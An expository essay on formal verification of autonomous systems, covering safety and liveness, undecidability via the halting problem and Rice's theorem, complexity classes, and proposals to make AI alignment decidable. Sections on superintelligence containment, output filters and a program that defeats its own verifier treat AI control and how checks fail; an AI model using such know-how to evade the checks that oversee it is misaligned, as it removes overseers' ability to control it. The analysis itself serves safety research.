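# Formal verification of safety properties of autonomous systems: decidability and computational tractability

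## What it means to verify a safety property

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of the behaviours allowed. Chip makers use it routinely, and programmers have applied it to compilers, cryptographic libraries and the operating-system kernel seL4. A proof covers every run of a system, while testing examines only some of them. This difference matters most for autonomous systems, such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents, which choose actions without a person approving each one. A rare failure of such a system can injure someone, and tests easily miss rare failures.

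For some kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system is safe. For others, an algorithm exists but may take too long to be practical.

### What a proof needs and what it establishes

A verifier is a program that looks for a proof that a system satisfies a property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists its three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of the environment, and the property Φ to verify. The verifier returns yes or no. It usually supplies a counterexample with a no, which is a run of the system that violates Φ. Some tools also attach a certificate to a yes, which is evidence, such as a proof, that another program can check.

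Take a warehouse robot that carries parcels across a floor of square cells and must never enter a cell occupied by a person. The three inputs could look like this:

- S: at each step the robot stays where it is or moves to one of the four neighbouring cells. It moves into a cell only if its sensors show nobody in that cell and nobody in the four cells next to it.
- E: at each step, while the robot moves, every person stays put or moves to one of the four neighbouring cells.
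- Φ: whenever the robot arrives in a new cell, no person is in that cell.

To prove this, suppose the robot arrives in a cell and a person is there. Under E, people can move at most one cell per step, so one step earlier that person was in the same cell or an adjacent one. The robot's rule forbids entering a cell in that case, so the collision cannot happen. This holds for any running time, number of people and floor size.

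If people can run two cells in a step, the same verifier, given the same robot, returns no. The counterexample is a person who starts two cells away from the robot's target and reaches it at the same moment as the robot. The earlier proof therefore shows only that Φ holds if S describes the robot and E describes the people. A sensor that misses someone crouching behind a crate breaks the first condition, and someone who jumps down from a shelf breaks the second. In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), Jeannette Wing says the reason to write E down is that it makes the assumptions about the surroundings explicit.

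Φ can also be wrong. As written, it permits the robot to stand still while a person walks into it, which the warehouse owner may not have intended. The same problem arises in pure mathematics. Before publishing a proof of a 47-year-old conjecture in November 2026, Anthropic checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported the company's caution that Lean confirms the statement encoded in the formal files, but not that this statement matches the paper's claims.

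Modelling the environment is rarely the hard part of verifying ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that such software runs on a fixed and known machine model, whereas a robot's designers know its environment only in part. For some systems, according to *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022), a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment may be impossible. *Research Priorities* suggests one alternative, which is to prove only that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. For the warehouse robot, this would mean proving that it never moves into a cell that its own sensors report as occupied. That is easier to prove, but it does not rule out a collision with the person behind the crate, whom its sensors may miss.

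*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) distinguishes two broad ways to prove a property. Deductive verification derives the property from a logical description of the system, while algorithmic verification checks it against all possible executions of a model. The leading algorithmic method is model checking, which suits systems that can be described as a set of states with transitions between them. Robotics researchers mostly describe their systems that way. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) counted 117 papers that used state-transition models, against 12 that used differential equations, the next most common choice.

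In practice, projects often verify only part of the robot. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an inspection robot with a dedicated safety function, which a model checker verified against formal requirements. A fully deterministic model was infeasible because the sensor data vary.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that a robot never enters an occupied cell. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot delivers its parcels. Leslie Lamport drew this distinction informally in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition of liveness alongside one of safety.

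They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state simply repeats for ever. A property is a set of executions, namely the acceptable ones. Then:

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Alpern and Schneider call such a beginning "irremediable".
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that lies in P.

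For the robot, the ban on occupied cells is a safety property. If the robot breaks it at step 4,017, the record of the first 4,017 steps settles the matter, and nothing the robot does afterwards undoes the collision. "Every parcel that the robot picks up eventually reaches the loading bay" is a liveness property. Suppose the robot has been circling with a parcel for a million steps. That looks bad, but it does not refute the property, because the robot might deliver at step 1,000,001. No finite observation can ever rule this out. (The definition asks only that a suitable continuation exists as a sequence of states. The robot need not be able to produce it, so even a flat battery refutes nothing by itself.)

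Adding a deadline to a delivery requirement makes it a safety property. "Every parcel reaches the bay within 600 steps of pick-up" is one, because if a parcel is still on the robot after 600 steps, the violation has occurred within a finite run and nothing the robot does later can undo it. An observer can detect that the robot has violated a delivery requirement only if the requirement sets a specific time limit.

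*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows that safety and liveness properties also call for different proofs. A safety proof needs an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad thing. A liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of cells between the robot and the bay. The warehouse rule gives no such quantity, because a person who never leaves a narrow aisle will hold the robot up indefinitely. A proof of delivery therefore needs more assumptions about people than the proof of safety did.

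Most requirements that people care about combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robot stays below walking pace until it reaches the bay, and it does reach the bay" combines a speed limit, which is a safety property, with eventual arrival, which is a liveness property. The safety property alone is easy to satisfy, since a robot that never moves never exceeds the speed limit.

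### Whether any algorithm exists

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Suppose a warehouse has 400 cells, one person, and one robot whose next move depends only on where the two of them are. Then there are 400 × 400 = 160,000 combinations of positions. A program can list every combination the two can reach and check whether any leads to a collision. The program always finishes because the number of combinations is finite, so safety is decidable for all robots of this kind.

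Even if control programs have unlimited memory, a verifier can simulate the robot step by step and try every move that the people could make. Safety properties are finitely refutable, so if a collision is possible, it happens after a finite number of steps and the simulation will find it. If no collision is possible, the simulation runs forever, and the verifier can never stop and conclude that the robot is safe. The question "can this robot collide?" is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every yes in finite time but may run forever when the answer is no.

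Whether an unrestricted program is safe is undecidable. No algorithm can answer correctly for every program, for the same reason that none can determine whether every program will halt. It follows that "safe" is not semi-decidable as "unsafe" is. If it were, one could decide the question by running both searches side by side until one finished.

Undecidability means that no single algorithm can determine, for every robot in the class, whether it can collide. Each robot still either can collide or cannot, and a proof for one robot may be three sentences long, like the one above.

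Verifiers cope with this by giving something up. A sound verifier never calls an unsafe system safe. A complete verifier proves every safe system safe. Each is trivial to achieve alone: a program that always answers "not proved" is sound, and one that always answers "safe" is complete. Two less silly examples:

- A tester simulates 1,000 shifts and calls the robot safe if no collision occurs. Safe robots always pass, so the method is complete. It is unsound, because a robot that collides once in 50,000 shifts will probably pass too.
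- A cautious verifier assumes that people may move up to two cells in a step although in fact they move at most one. Its model is an over-approximation: it contains every real behaviour and some others. The verifier is sound, but it is incomplete, because it rejects the perfectly safe robot described earlier.

Seshia and colleagues expect the second kind of error to make verification useless in practice for city traffic, because over-approximate models would produce too many spurious bug reports. If a class of problems is undecidable, no verifier for it can be sound, complete and guaranteed to terminate, because such a verifier would decide the class.

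### What an answer costs

Seshia and colleagues ask for decision procedures and also ask that they be efficient. Whether any algorithm answers correctly on every instance is a separate question from whether one does so soon enough to be useful.

In complexity theory, the second question becomes how the running time grows with the size n of the instance. The figures below compare n² steps with 2ⁿ steps and show how long each would take on a computer that runs a billion steps a second.

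| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 300 | 90,000 | 90 microseconds | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 6 × 10⁷³ years |

A computer a million times faster would cut the 13 days to about a second but would make no practical difference to the last row. And 300 is a small number here, since a controller with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states.

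Theorists sort decidable problems into classes by the time or memory they need in the worst case. Later sections use six of them.

- P: problems that an algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Tractable" means membership in P.
- NP: problems in which every yes has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. "Can the robot collide within n steps?" is one, and the certificate is the list of moves that leads to the collision.
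- coNP: the mirror image, in which every no has such a certificate. "Is the robot safe for the next n steps?" is the corresponding example, because one bad run refutes it.
- PSPACE: problems that an algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: like NP, except that the certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.
- EXPSPACE: problems that an algorithm solves with an exponential amount of memory.

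P lies inside both NP and coNP, these two lie inside PSPACE, and then come NEXP and EXPSPACE, each containing the one before. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, so that a fast algorithm for the one would give a fast algorithm for all. (This has nothing to do with complete verifiers. The word is unfortunately the same.)

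Completeness for a complexity class proves that a verification problem is intractable only if the class is known to differ from P, and this has been proved for only some classes. The hierarchy theorems of the 1960s and 1970s show that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time or memory. It follows that NP is smaller than NEXP and that PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE, so a NEXP-complete or EXPSPACE-complete verification problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Problems complete for NP, coNP or PSPACE are believed to have none either, but nobody has shown that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. Some problems that seemed hard have later turned out to be in P. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) reports that testing whether a number is prime had been known to be in NP since the mid-1970s, and that three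 researchers in Kanpur showed in 2002 that it is in P.

The belief that P differs from NP is strong, but confidence in it has recently shifted. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions with three variables each. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that Lean had checked OpenAI's proof, that outside specialists had yet to examine it, and that the new algorithm is subexponential but not polynomial. A month later, Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, already counted the hypothesis as refuted. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026),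 he put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96%. The refutation had lowered it from 97% to 95%, and it rose a point when both companies published proofs of an algebraic analogue. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now seemed to him not far away.

If the algorithms are correct, their effect on verification is limited. Any published claim that a verification task needs exponential time would be unsupported if it depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Completeness results would still hold, as would the separations that follow from the hierarchy theorems.

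### Hard problems with easy instances

All these classes describe the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of a given size, and the instance an engineer needs to solve may be much easier. For example, the travelling-salesman problem is to find a round trip through a set of places within a given distance, and it is NP-complete. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes an instance with 24,978 places in Sweden. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597. By June a research team had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, and in May 2004 this lower bound reached 855,597, which proved that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest possible. The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine, far less than trying every route would take.

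The fourteen months in between were spent ruling out a shorter tour, and verification has a similar imbalance. A collision is easy to check once found, but proving that none can occur means accounting for every possible run. SAT solvers, which handle problems like 3-SAT, nevertheless routinely produce such proofs for industrial chip designs, because real circuits have structure that the worst-case instances lack.

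The Swedish result may not hold for another map, and a verifier that finished overnight on one version of a controller may fail to finish on the next. Designers can, however, make a system easier to verify. The warehouse robot's rule depends on only five cells, so thePROOF did not need to account for the size of the floor. A neural network trained to steer the same robot might collide just as rarely, but there would be no three-sentence proof of its safety.

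## Why no program can check every program for safety

The warehouse robot was easy to verify because its designers gave it a simple rule. A general-purpose verifier would also have to handle control programs that run other software, search for mathematical proofs or have no recognisable purpose. No verifier can handle all of them. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

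### The halting problem

Suppose a program H solves the halting problem. Given any program p and input x, H always finishes and correctly returns "halts" or "runs forever" for p run on x. The following argument, as given in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024), shows that H cannot exist.

1. Write a new program q whose input is a program p. (Programs are pieces of text, so one program can be the input of another, or of itself.)
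2. Let q begin by running H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
3. If H returns "halts", q enters an endless loop. If H returns "runs forever", q stops at once.
4. Now run q on its own text. If H returns "halts" for this case, q loops forever, so H was wrong. If H returns "runs forever", q stops, so H was wrong again.

The argument holds for any program H, whether it is a neural network or a library of every known theorem, because q can contain H as a subroutine.

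Stephen Kleene gave this argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the problem nor the argument there. Turing did prove that it is undecidable whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is closer to what verifiers check. If the symbol is a command that a robot must never issue, then "this program never prints it" is a safety property.

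### From halting to safety

For any program M and any input x, we can build a robot controller C that keeps the robot parked while it runs M on x. M has no access to the motors. If M ever stops, C drives the robot into an occupied cell.

The robot hits someone if M halts on x and otherwise stays parked forever, so C is safe exactly when M never halts on x. Suppose a verifier could decide safety for every controller. Then one could find out whether M halts on x by writing C, which takes a few extra lines of code, and submitting it to the verifier. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such verifier can exist.

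M must be isolated from the motors. Otherwise, it might cause a collision and then run forever, and the answer "unsafe" would no longer show that M halts. The robot must also be capable of the forbidden act. If it has no motors, every controller is safe and the question is trivial.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in his doctoral dissertation of 1951 that the same obstacle affects almost every question about what programs do. His theorem says that a property of programs is undecidable if it meets two conditions:

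- It is non-trivial, which means that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.
- It concerns behaviour only. If two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, and fail to halt on the same inputs, then either both have the property or neither does.

The proof generalises the argument about the parked robot. Suppose a verifier V decides such a property, and assume that a program that runs forever on every input without producing anything lacks it. (If that program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Because the property is non-trivial, some other program b has it. For any program M and input x, we can write a program t that runs M on x, discards the result, and then runs b. If M halts on x, t behaves exactly like b and has the property; otherwise, t behaves like the endless program and lacks it. Checking t with V would therefore determine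 whether M halts on x.

A robot acts instead of returning a result, so its sequence of actions counts as its output. The theorem then also covers liveness properties, such as eventually delivering every parcel.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to AI alignment and gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a program can settle by counting. The theorem also does not cover questions about running time, because two programs can compute the same outputs at different speeds. One such question, whether a program stops within 1,000 steps, can be decided by running the program for that many steps.

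### Why violations can be confirmed and safety cannot

Simulation eventually finds a violation in any unsafe controller, even if there are infinitely many possible inputs. The verifier can run the controller on the first input for one step, then on the first two for two steps each, and so on, so that an endless run on one input never blocks the others.

No such method exists for confirming that a controller is safe. For the parked robot, such a method would have to confirm that M never halts. Hamkins and Nenu point out that some endless runs are easy to recognise, because a program that returns to an earlier configuration, with the same memory contents and the same next instruction, will repeat the same loop forever. The difficult cases are programs that run forever without ever repeating a configuration.

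For example, suppose the robot stays parked while its computer checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and drives into an occupied cell if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. If he was wrong, a long enough simulation will reach the collision. If he was right, the robot is safe, but the simulation never repeats a configuration and never ends. Establishing that the robot is safe would then require a mathematical argument that also proves Goldbach's conjecture.

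This asymmetry also limits formal proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, and it is sound if everything it proves is true. A program can list all of a system's proofs one after another. If every safe controller had a safety proof in a sound system, a program could confirm that a controller is safe by searching the list until it found the proof. Safety would then be semi-decidable, which it is not. So every sound formal system leaves some safe controllers without a safety proof, which is a version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem.

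Some liveness properties are even harder to decide. The main undecidability result in Turing's paper concerned whether a program keeps producing digits forever, and "the robot never stops delivering parcels" has the same form. No finite observation can confirm or refute it. According to Hamkins and Nenu, this problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, so even an imaginary device that answered every halting question could not decide it.

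### Whether a superintelligence can be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They describe such a machine as a program R that receives the state of the world D as its input and acts on the world accordingly. They then split the containment problem into two parts:

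- The harming problem is to compute a function Harm(R, D), which returns true if running R on D will harm humans and false otherwise.
- The control problem is to compute a function Control(R, D), which lets R run on D if and only if this does not harm humans.

Control depends on Harm, so the proof only has to show that Harm is uncomputable. It uses a program, HaltHarm, that runs a Turing machine T on an input I and, if T halts, calls a procedure that harms humans. This is the same construction as the parked robot. A program that correctly predicted whether HaltHarm does harm for every T and I would solve the halting problem, so no program computes Harm, and containment is impossible in this sense.

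So far the theorem is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, and so run any program; that the state of the world can contain any program as input; and that R's programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They argue that formal verification does not avoid the problem, because it works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not operate under those restrictions.

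Many press reports presented the paper as proof that nobody can build complex AI systems without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied in February 2021. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* accepts the mathematics, which it traces back to Rice, but makes two objections to the conclusion.

One objection is that engineers verify particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, even though programs in general are not. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The other objection is to the assumption that an AI system can run any program. Engineers could build one that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and CSER sees no reason why a highly capable system would need to,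 since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. CSER concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice.

The first objection is correct, but it seems only to restate the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues write that no single algorithm solves every instance, which leaves open whether some method works for a given machine. The second objection is weaker than it once was, because AI agents that write and run their own programs are now common, and nobody decides in advance what those programs will be.

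However, the ability to run any program is not enough to make a system's safety undecidable. Suppose the warehouse robot has a spare processor, not connected to its wheels, on which staff can run any program. The short proof that the robot never enters an occupied cell still holds. It holds even if those programs choose where the robot goes next, provided that the rule about occupied cells can block each move. HaltHarm is undecidable because the harmful act follows whenever T halts, with no rule to block it. Computability theory does not settle whether anyone can write a rule that blocks all the harms that matter, which is the harder question for a very capable system.

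### Every program, always an answer, always correct

The theorem rules out a verifier that takes any program as input, always returns an answer, and is always correct. Useful verifiers exist if we drop one of these requirements.

No program can check every program, but a table of correct answers exists for any finite collection of programs, although nobody may know which table is right (Valmari, 2013, *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*). Finding the right table can take decades. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 Turing machines with only five states that researchers believed ran forever, though they had been unable to prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a proof checked by the proof assistant Coq. The participants did this without a general method for deciding halting, since none exists.

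Limiting the programs to finite memory also makes the safety check possible, and *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* gives finite memory as the exception to the general impossibility. Melo and colleagues instead propose restricting AI systems to those that are guaranteed to halt.

Another approach is to cover nearly all programs and ignore the rest. Hamkins and Miasnikov, in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, describe an algorithm that decides halting for almost all Turing machines of a certain type, meaning that the share it covers approaches 100% as the number of states grows. The algorithm works because these machines use a tape that ends on the left, and a machine with randomly chosen instructions nearly always runs off that end before it repeats a state. Simulating an n-state machine for n steps is therefore enough to detect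 this. Valmari considers such cases an anomaly that accounts for the result. The finding is of little use to someone verifying a robot, because control programs are not random tables of instructions.

A verifier may return "don't know" or never finish. Valmari describes a tester that simulates a program on its input, with combined size n, for up to 9 to the power 9ⁿ steps. It returns "halts" if the program stops within that limit, "runs forever" if a configuration repeats, and "don't know" otherwise. The tester is never wrong, but it would take too long to run in practice.

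Every tester of this kind fails on infinitely many programs, but for each program, some tester gives the correct answer. If a tester cannot resolve a program, the correct answer can be added to it as a special case. By the halting argument, there is another program that the new tester cannot resolve, so this process can be repeated indefinitely.

Practical tools mostly make this trade. Type checkers, which examine a program's text for operations that make no sense, reject some programs that would never go wrong. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of a short function that applies its argument to itself, which ordinary type systems reject. Such false alarms take work to resolve. According to *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, if a tool had a 5% false alarm rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines, people would need several person-years to prove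 by hand that no error was possible.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows that a verifier that is never wrong must miss some programs that people can easily prove harmless. Let V be a verifier that always finishes, does no harm itself and is never wrong, though it may return "don't know". Let g be a program that runs V on g's own text, does something harmful if V returns "harmless", and otherwise stops. V can never return "harmless" for g, because g would then do harm and V would be wrong. So g always stops without doing harm. Anyone who trusts V to be never wrong can therefore conclude that g is harmless, even though V cannot return that answer.

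Adding g to V as a special case produces a new verifier, and somebody can then write a new g for that verifier. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that this is a worst-case result and that V may still handle a vast number of interesting programs. They also speculate that programs which call their own verifier may not be far-fetched once AI systems have general-purpose abilities. That worry is reasonable, but a designer who wants a system verified can leave the verifier out of the system.

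Some methods are **not always correct**. These include testing and what *Software is infrastructure* calls "soundy" analyses, which are sound except for some cases that experts know about and accept so that the tool can handle large programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues say that such a verifier can at best have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, citing a 2005 paper by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler. Valmari's account of that paper is less encouraging. In his account, the paper covers programming languages in which every program has many equivalent copies at each large size. For these languages, there is a fixed positive error rate that every tester reaches at infinitely many program sizes. A tester can get below any chosen rate at infinitely many other sizes, so its error rate may rise and fall as programs grow. All these rates give equal weight to every program of a given size,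 including the vast majority that no engineer would write, so they do not predict how a verifier will perform on real controllers.

*The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* lists automation as another requirement that a project can drop. A person can then examine a particular program and supply the idea that the tool could not find.

### A limit on fixed proof systems

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) presents another impossibility result, without mentioning halting. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how much information a string of bits contains. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close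 to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records.

Hasan encodes a single decision of an AI system as a string x containing the input, the system's output and the policy the output must satisfy. P(x) is the statement that the output satisfies the policy on that input, and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Let T be a sound formal system that can express statements about P and K, and whose proofs a program can list. The theorem is that for all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

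Suppose T proved that K(x) is greater than n for some x and some very large n. A program could then list T's proofs until it found a proof that some K(x) is greater than n, and print that x. The program needs to contain only the rules of T, which take a fixed number of bits, and n, which takes roughly log n bits. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and n is 10,100, the whole program needs about 10,030 bits. It prints x, so K(x) is at most 10,030. But T is sound and proved that K(x) is greater than 10,100, which is a contradiction.

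Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove K(x) > n once n is large enough. Hasan's theorem follows from Chaitin's in one step, since a proof of "P(x) and K(x) > n" is also a proof of K(x) > n. This argument doesn't use any property of the policy, so the theorem would still hold if P(x) meant that x contains at least one zero.

Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant decisions above a certain complexity, but this does not follow. Suppose the policy is that the robot's speed must stay below one metre per second, the input is a camera image of ten million bits, and the output is a speed. A verifier can correctly compare the speed with the limit for every image, however complex. T cannot prove that the image is complex, but a safety engineer does not need to know that. Some policies do allow compliant decisions that T cannot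 prove compliant, for example when the output is itself a program that must never perform a forbidden act. This is because safety is not semi-decidable, regardless of the input's complexity.

Valmari shows that if a tester is never wrong and never returns "don't know" for any program of up to n characters, its own length must be at least n characters, minus a constant. No fixed tester can therefore give a correct, definite answer for every program.

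Both results concern one fixed proof system or tester applied to an unlimited supply of cases, so they do not show that any particular AI system is impossible to verify. The claim that a given controller is safe on all inputs is a single statement, about as long as the description of the controller and its environment, and it can be proved without going through the inputs one by one. The proof for the warehouse robot covers sensor readings of any complexity. If T is too weak to prove some controller safe, mathematicians can add axioms, but they then need a reason to believe that the stronger system is still sound.

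Hasan recommends that AI systems attach to each output a proof that it complies with the policy, so that the verifier only has to check a proof rather than search for one. But if T contains no proof that an output complies, the system has nothing to attach.

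## Whether guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable

The parked robot, HaltHarm and the proof of Rice's theorem all depend on a computation that may never end. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue that alignment becomes decidable if we allow only systems that always halt. The argument first appeared in a preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). Their constructions work, but mostly for a reason other than halting.

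### The judge function and the exhaustive check

Melo and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, the problem of stating what people want, from inner alignment, the question whether a system does what its designers stated. They set the outer problem aside by assuming a judge function J. This is a program that takes an input i and an output o and returns true if o is acceptable for i. J must meet two conditions:

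- It rejects at least one pair of input and output.
- For every input, it accepts at least one output.

A model M is aligned if J accepts M's output on every input. Rice's theorem makes alignment undecidable for arbitrary programs, so Melo and colleagues turn to a restricted class. An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. A verifier can run the network on each one, pass each output to J, and return "aligned" if J accepts them all.

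This procedure always ends, but it may take far too long. A 1,000-character input at 8 bits per character has 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, cases to check. At a billion cases a second, this would take more than 10²³⁹¹ years. Melo and colleagues accept that the method is intractable and say that designers should aim for bounds like 2⁸⁰ rather than 2 to the power 1,000,000. Even 2⁸⁰ cases would take about 38 million years at the same speed, and an input of 80 bits holds only ten characters.

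### The output filter

Their more practical suggestion is to leave M unverified and filter what it produces:

1. Run M on the input i to get an output o.
2. Run J on i and o.
3. If J accepts, return o. Otherwise, return a default output that J accepts for i.

The filtered system is aligned by construction, because it returns only outputs that J accepts. The second condition on J ensures that a default exists. If the designers have not supplied one, a program can find it by trying outputs in order until J accepts one. For the warehouse robot, the input is a sensor reading, the output is a command, and the default is "stay". The robot then obeys its rule about occupied cells however badly M plans its route.

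Melo and colleagues offer the filter for any model that always halts, but it also works for other programs if a timer stops M and returns the default. In both cases, the guarantee doesn't require deciding anything about M itself. The filter adds running time, and the system is less useful whenever the default replaces M's answer. For example, a robot will hardly move if J rejects nearly all its commands.

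The guarantee is only as good as J, and Melo and colleagues say that defining J is the main difficulty in practice. The closest existing systems they name are Constitutional Classifiers, trained filters that detect and block harmful outputs from language models. They note that learned alignment of this kind lacks provable guarantees. One can still prove that no output gets past the filter unless the classifier accepts it, but nobody can prove that the classifier rejects everything harmful.

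### Agents in a loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, until it produces a token that marks the end. Nothing guarantees that it will produce this token, so deployed systems stop it after a fixed number of tokens. An agent adds an outer loop, in which a program repeatedly calls the model and acts on the results. J, as defined above, evaluates a single output of the model, and if the agent never halts, there may never be a final output for J to evaluate.

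Melo and colleagues propose a step counter for the outer loop. Once the counter reaches its limit, the system enters a final state that no input can make it leave. The counter can sit outside the model, or the model can contain a hidden parameter that forces its output to a fixed value after enough steps. They also allow the system to cycle among a set of final states, perhaps about 2⁵, that is small enough for specialists to examine each one.

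They also suggest a reward that falls with time, U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with the running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. An agent that maximises U has a reason to stop. But a trained system may not maximise the function its designers wrote down, which is the inner alignment problem, so the penalty cannot guarantee halting. An external counter can guarantee it, because the counter ends the loop whatever the model computes.

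### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues want engineers to build aligned systems from the start instead of testing arbitrary ones afterwards. They would start with a finite set of models proved to be aligned and a finite set of operations proved to preserve alignment. Every system built from these models using these operations is then aligned, and a program can list all such systems.

This works well for halting, since two networks that always halt will also halt when run one after the other. Alignment is harder to preserve. Suppose two warehouse robots each enter only cells that are empty at that moment. Each is safe alone, but together they can enter the same empty cell in the same step and collide. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reports that some AI agents that are provably safe on their own also behave unsafely in a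 group. This is consistent with the proposal, which requires a proof for every operation, but it means that adding a second robot counts as an operation and needs its own proof.

### Halting is not sufficient

Melo and colleagues conclude that if halting is decidable for a class of autonomous systems, other non-trivial properties of those systems, including alignment, are decidable too. This conclusion is false as stated, even with their caveats that a decidable question may still be intractable and that a system that always halts may still be misaligned.

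Take any program M, and let P be the following program, whose input is a whole number n:

1. Run M for n steps.
2. If M has stopped by then, output "collide".
3. Otherwise, output "stay".

Given a program M, let P be a program that takes a number n, simulates M for n steps, and outputs "stay" if M is still running and something else if M has stopped. P halts on every input. Let J be a test that accepts only "stay", and call P aligned if J accepts its output for every n. If M stops after 5,000 steps, P's output is acceptable for every n up to 4,999 and unacceptable from 5,000 onwards. If M never stops, P's output is always acceptable. So P is aligned exactly when M never halts, and a verifier that decided alignment for all always-halting programs would solve the halting problem.

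The construction is standard in computability theory. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, uses it to study functions computed by programs that must fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop begins. The text of such a program is enough to show that it always halts, but Matos shows that deciding whether it ever outputs 0 is exactly as hard as the halting problem. Requiring P to be fast does not make the problem decidable either, because the argument still holds if P runs M for only as many steps as n has digits, which lets P finish quickly on every input.

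J can cause the same difficulty even when the model is trivial. Suppose a model ignores its input and always outputs "stay", and J accepts "stay" on input n only if a given program M has not halted within n steps. J can accept another output, "wait", on every input to meet the two conditions. The model and J both always halt, but the model is aligned only if M never halts.

A halting guarantee does help in a more limited way, by making misalignment semi-decidable. Simulation eventually finds any bad output of an arbitrary program, but it cannot confirm that the program will never produce an output. A program that always halts can be misaligned only by producing a bad output, which simulation will eventually find. Matos gives the similar example of deciding whether two programs compute the same function. An algorithm can confirm any difference between programs with the restricted loops by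 comparing their outputs, but no algorithm can confirm every difference, or every match, between arbitrary programs.

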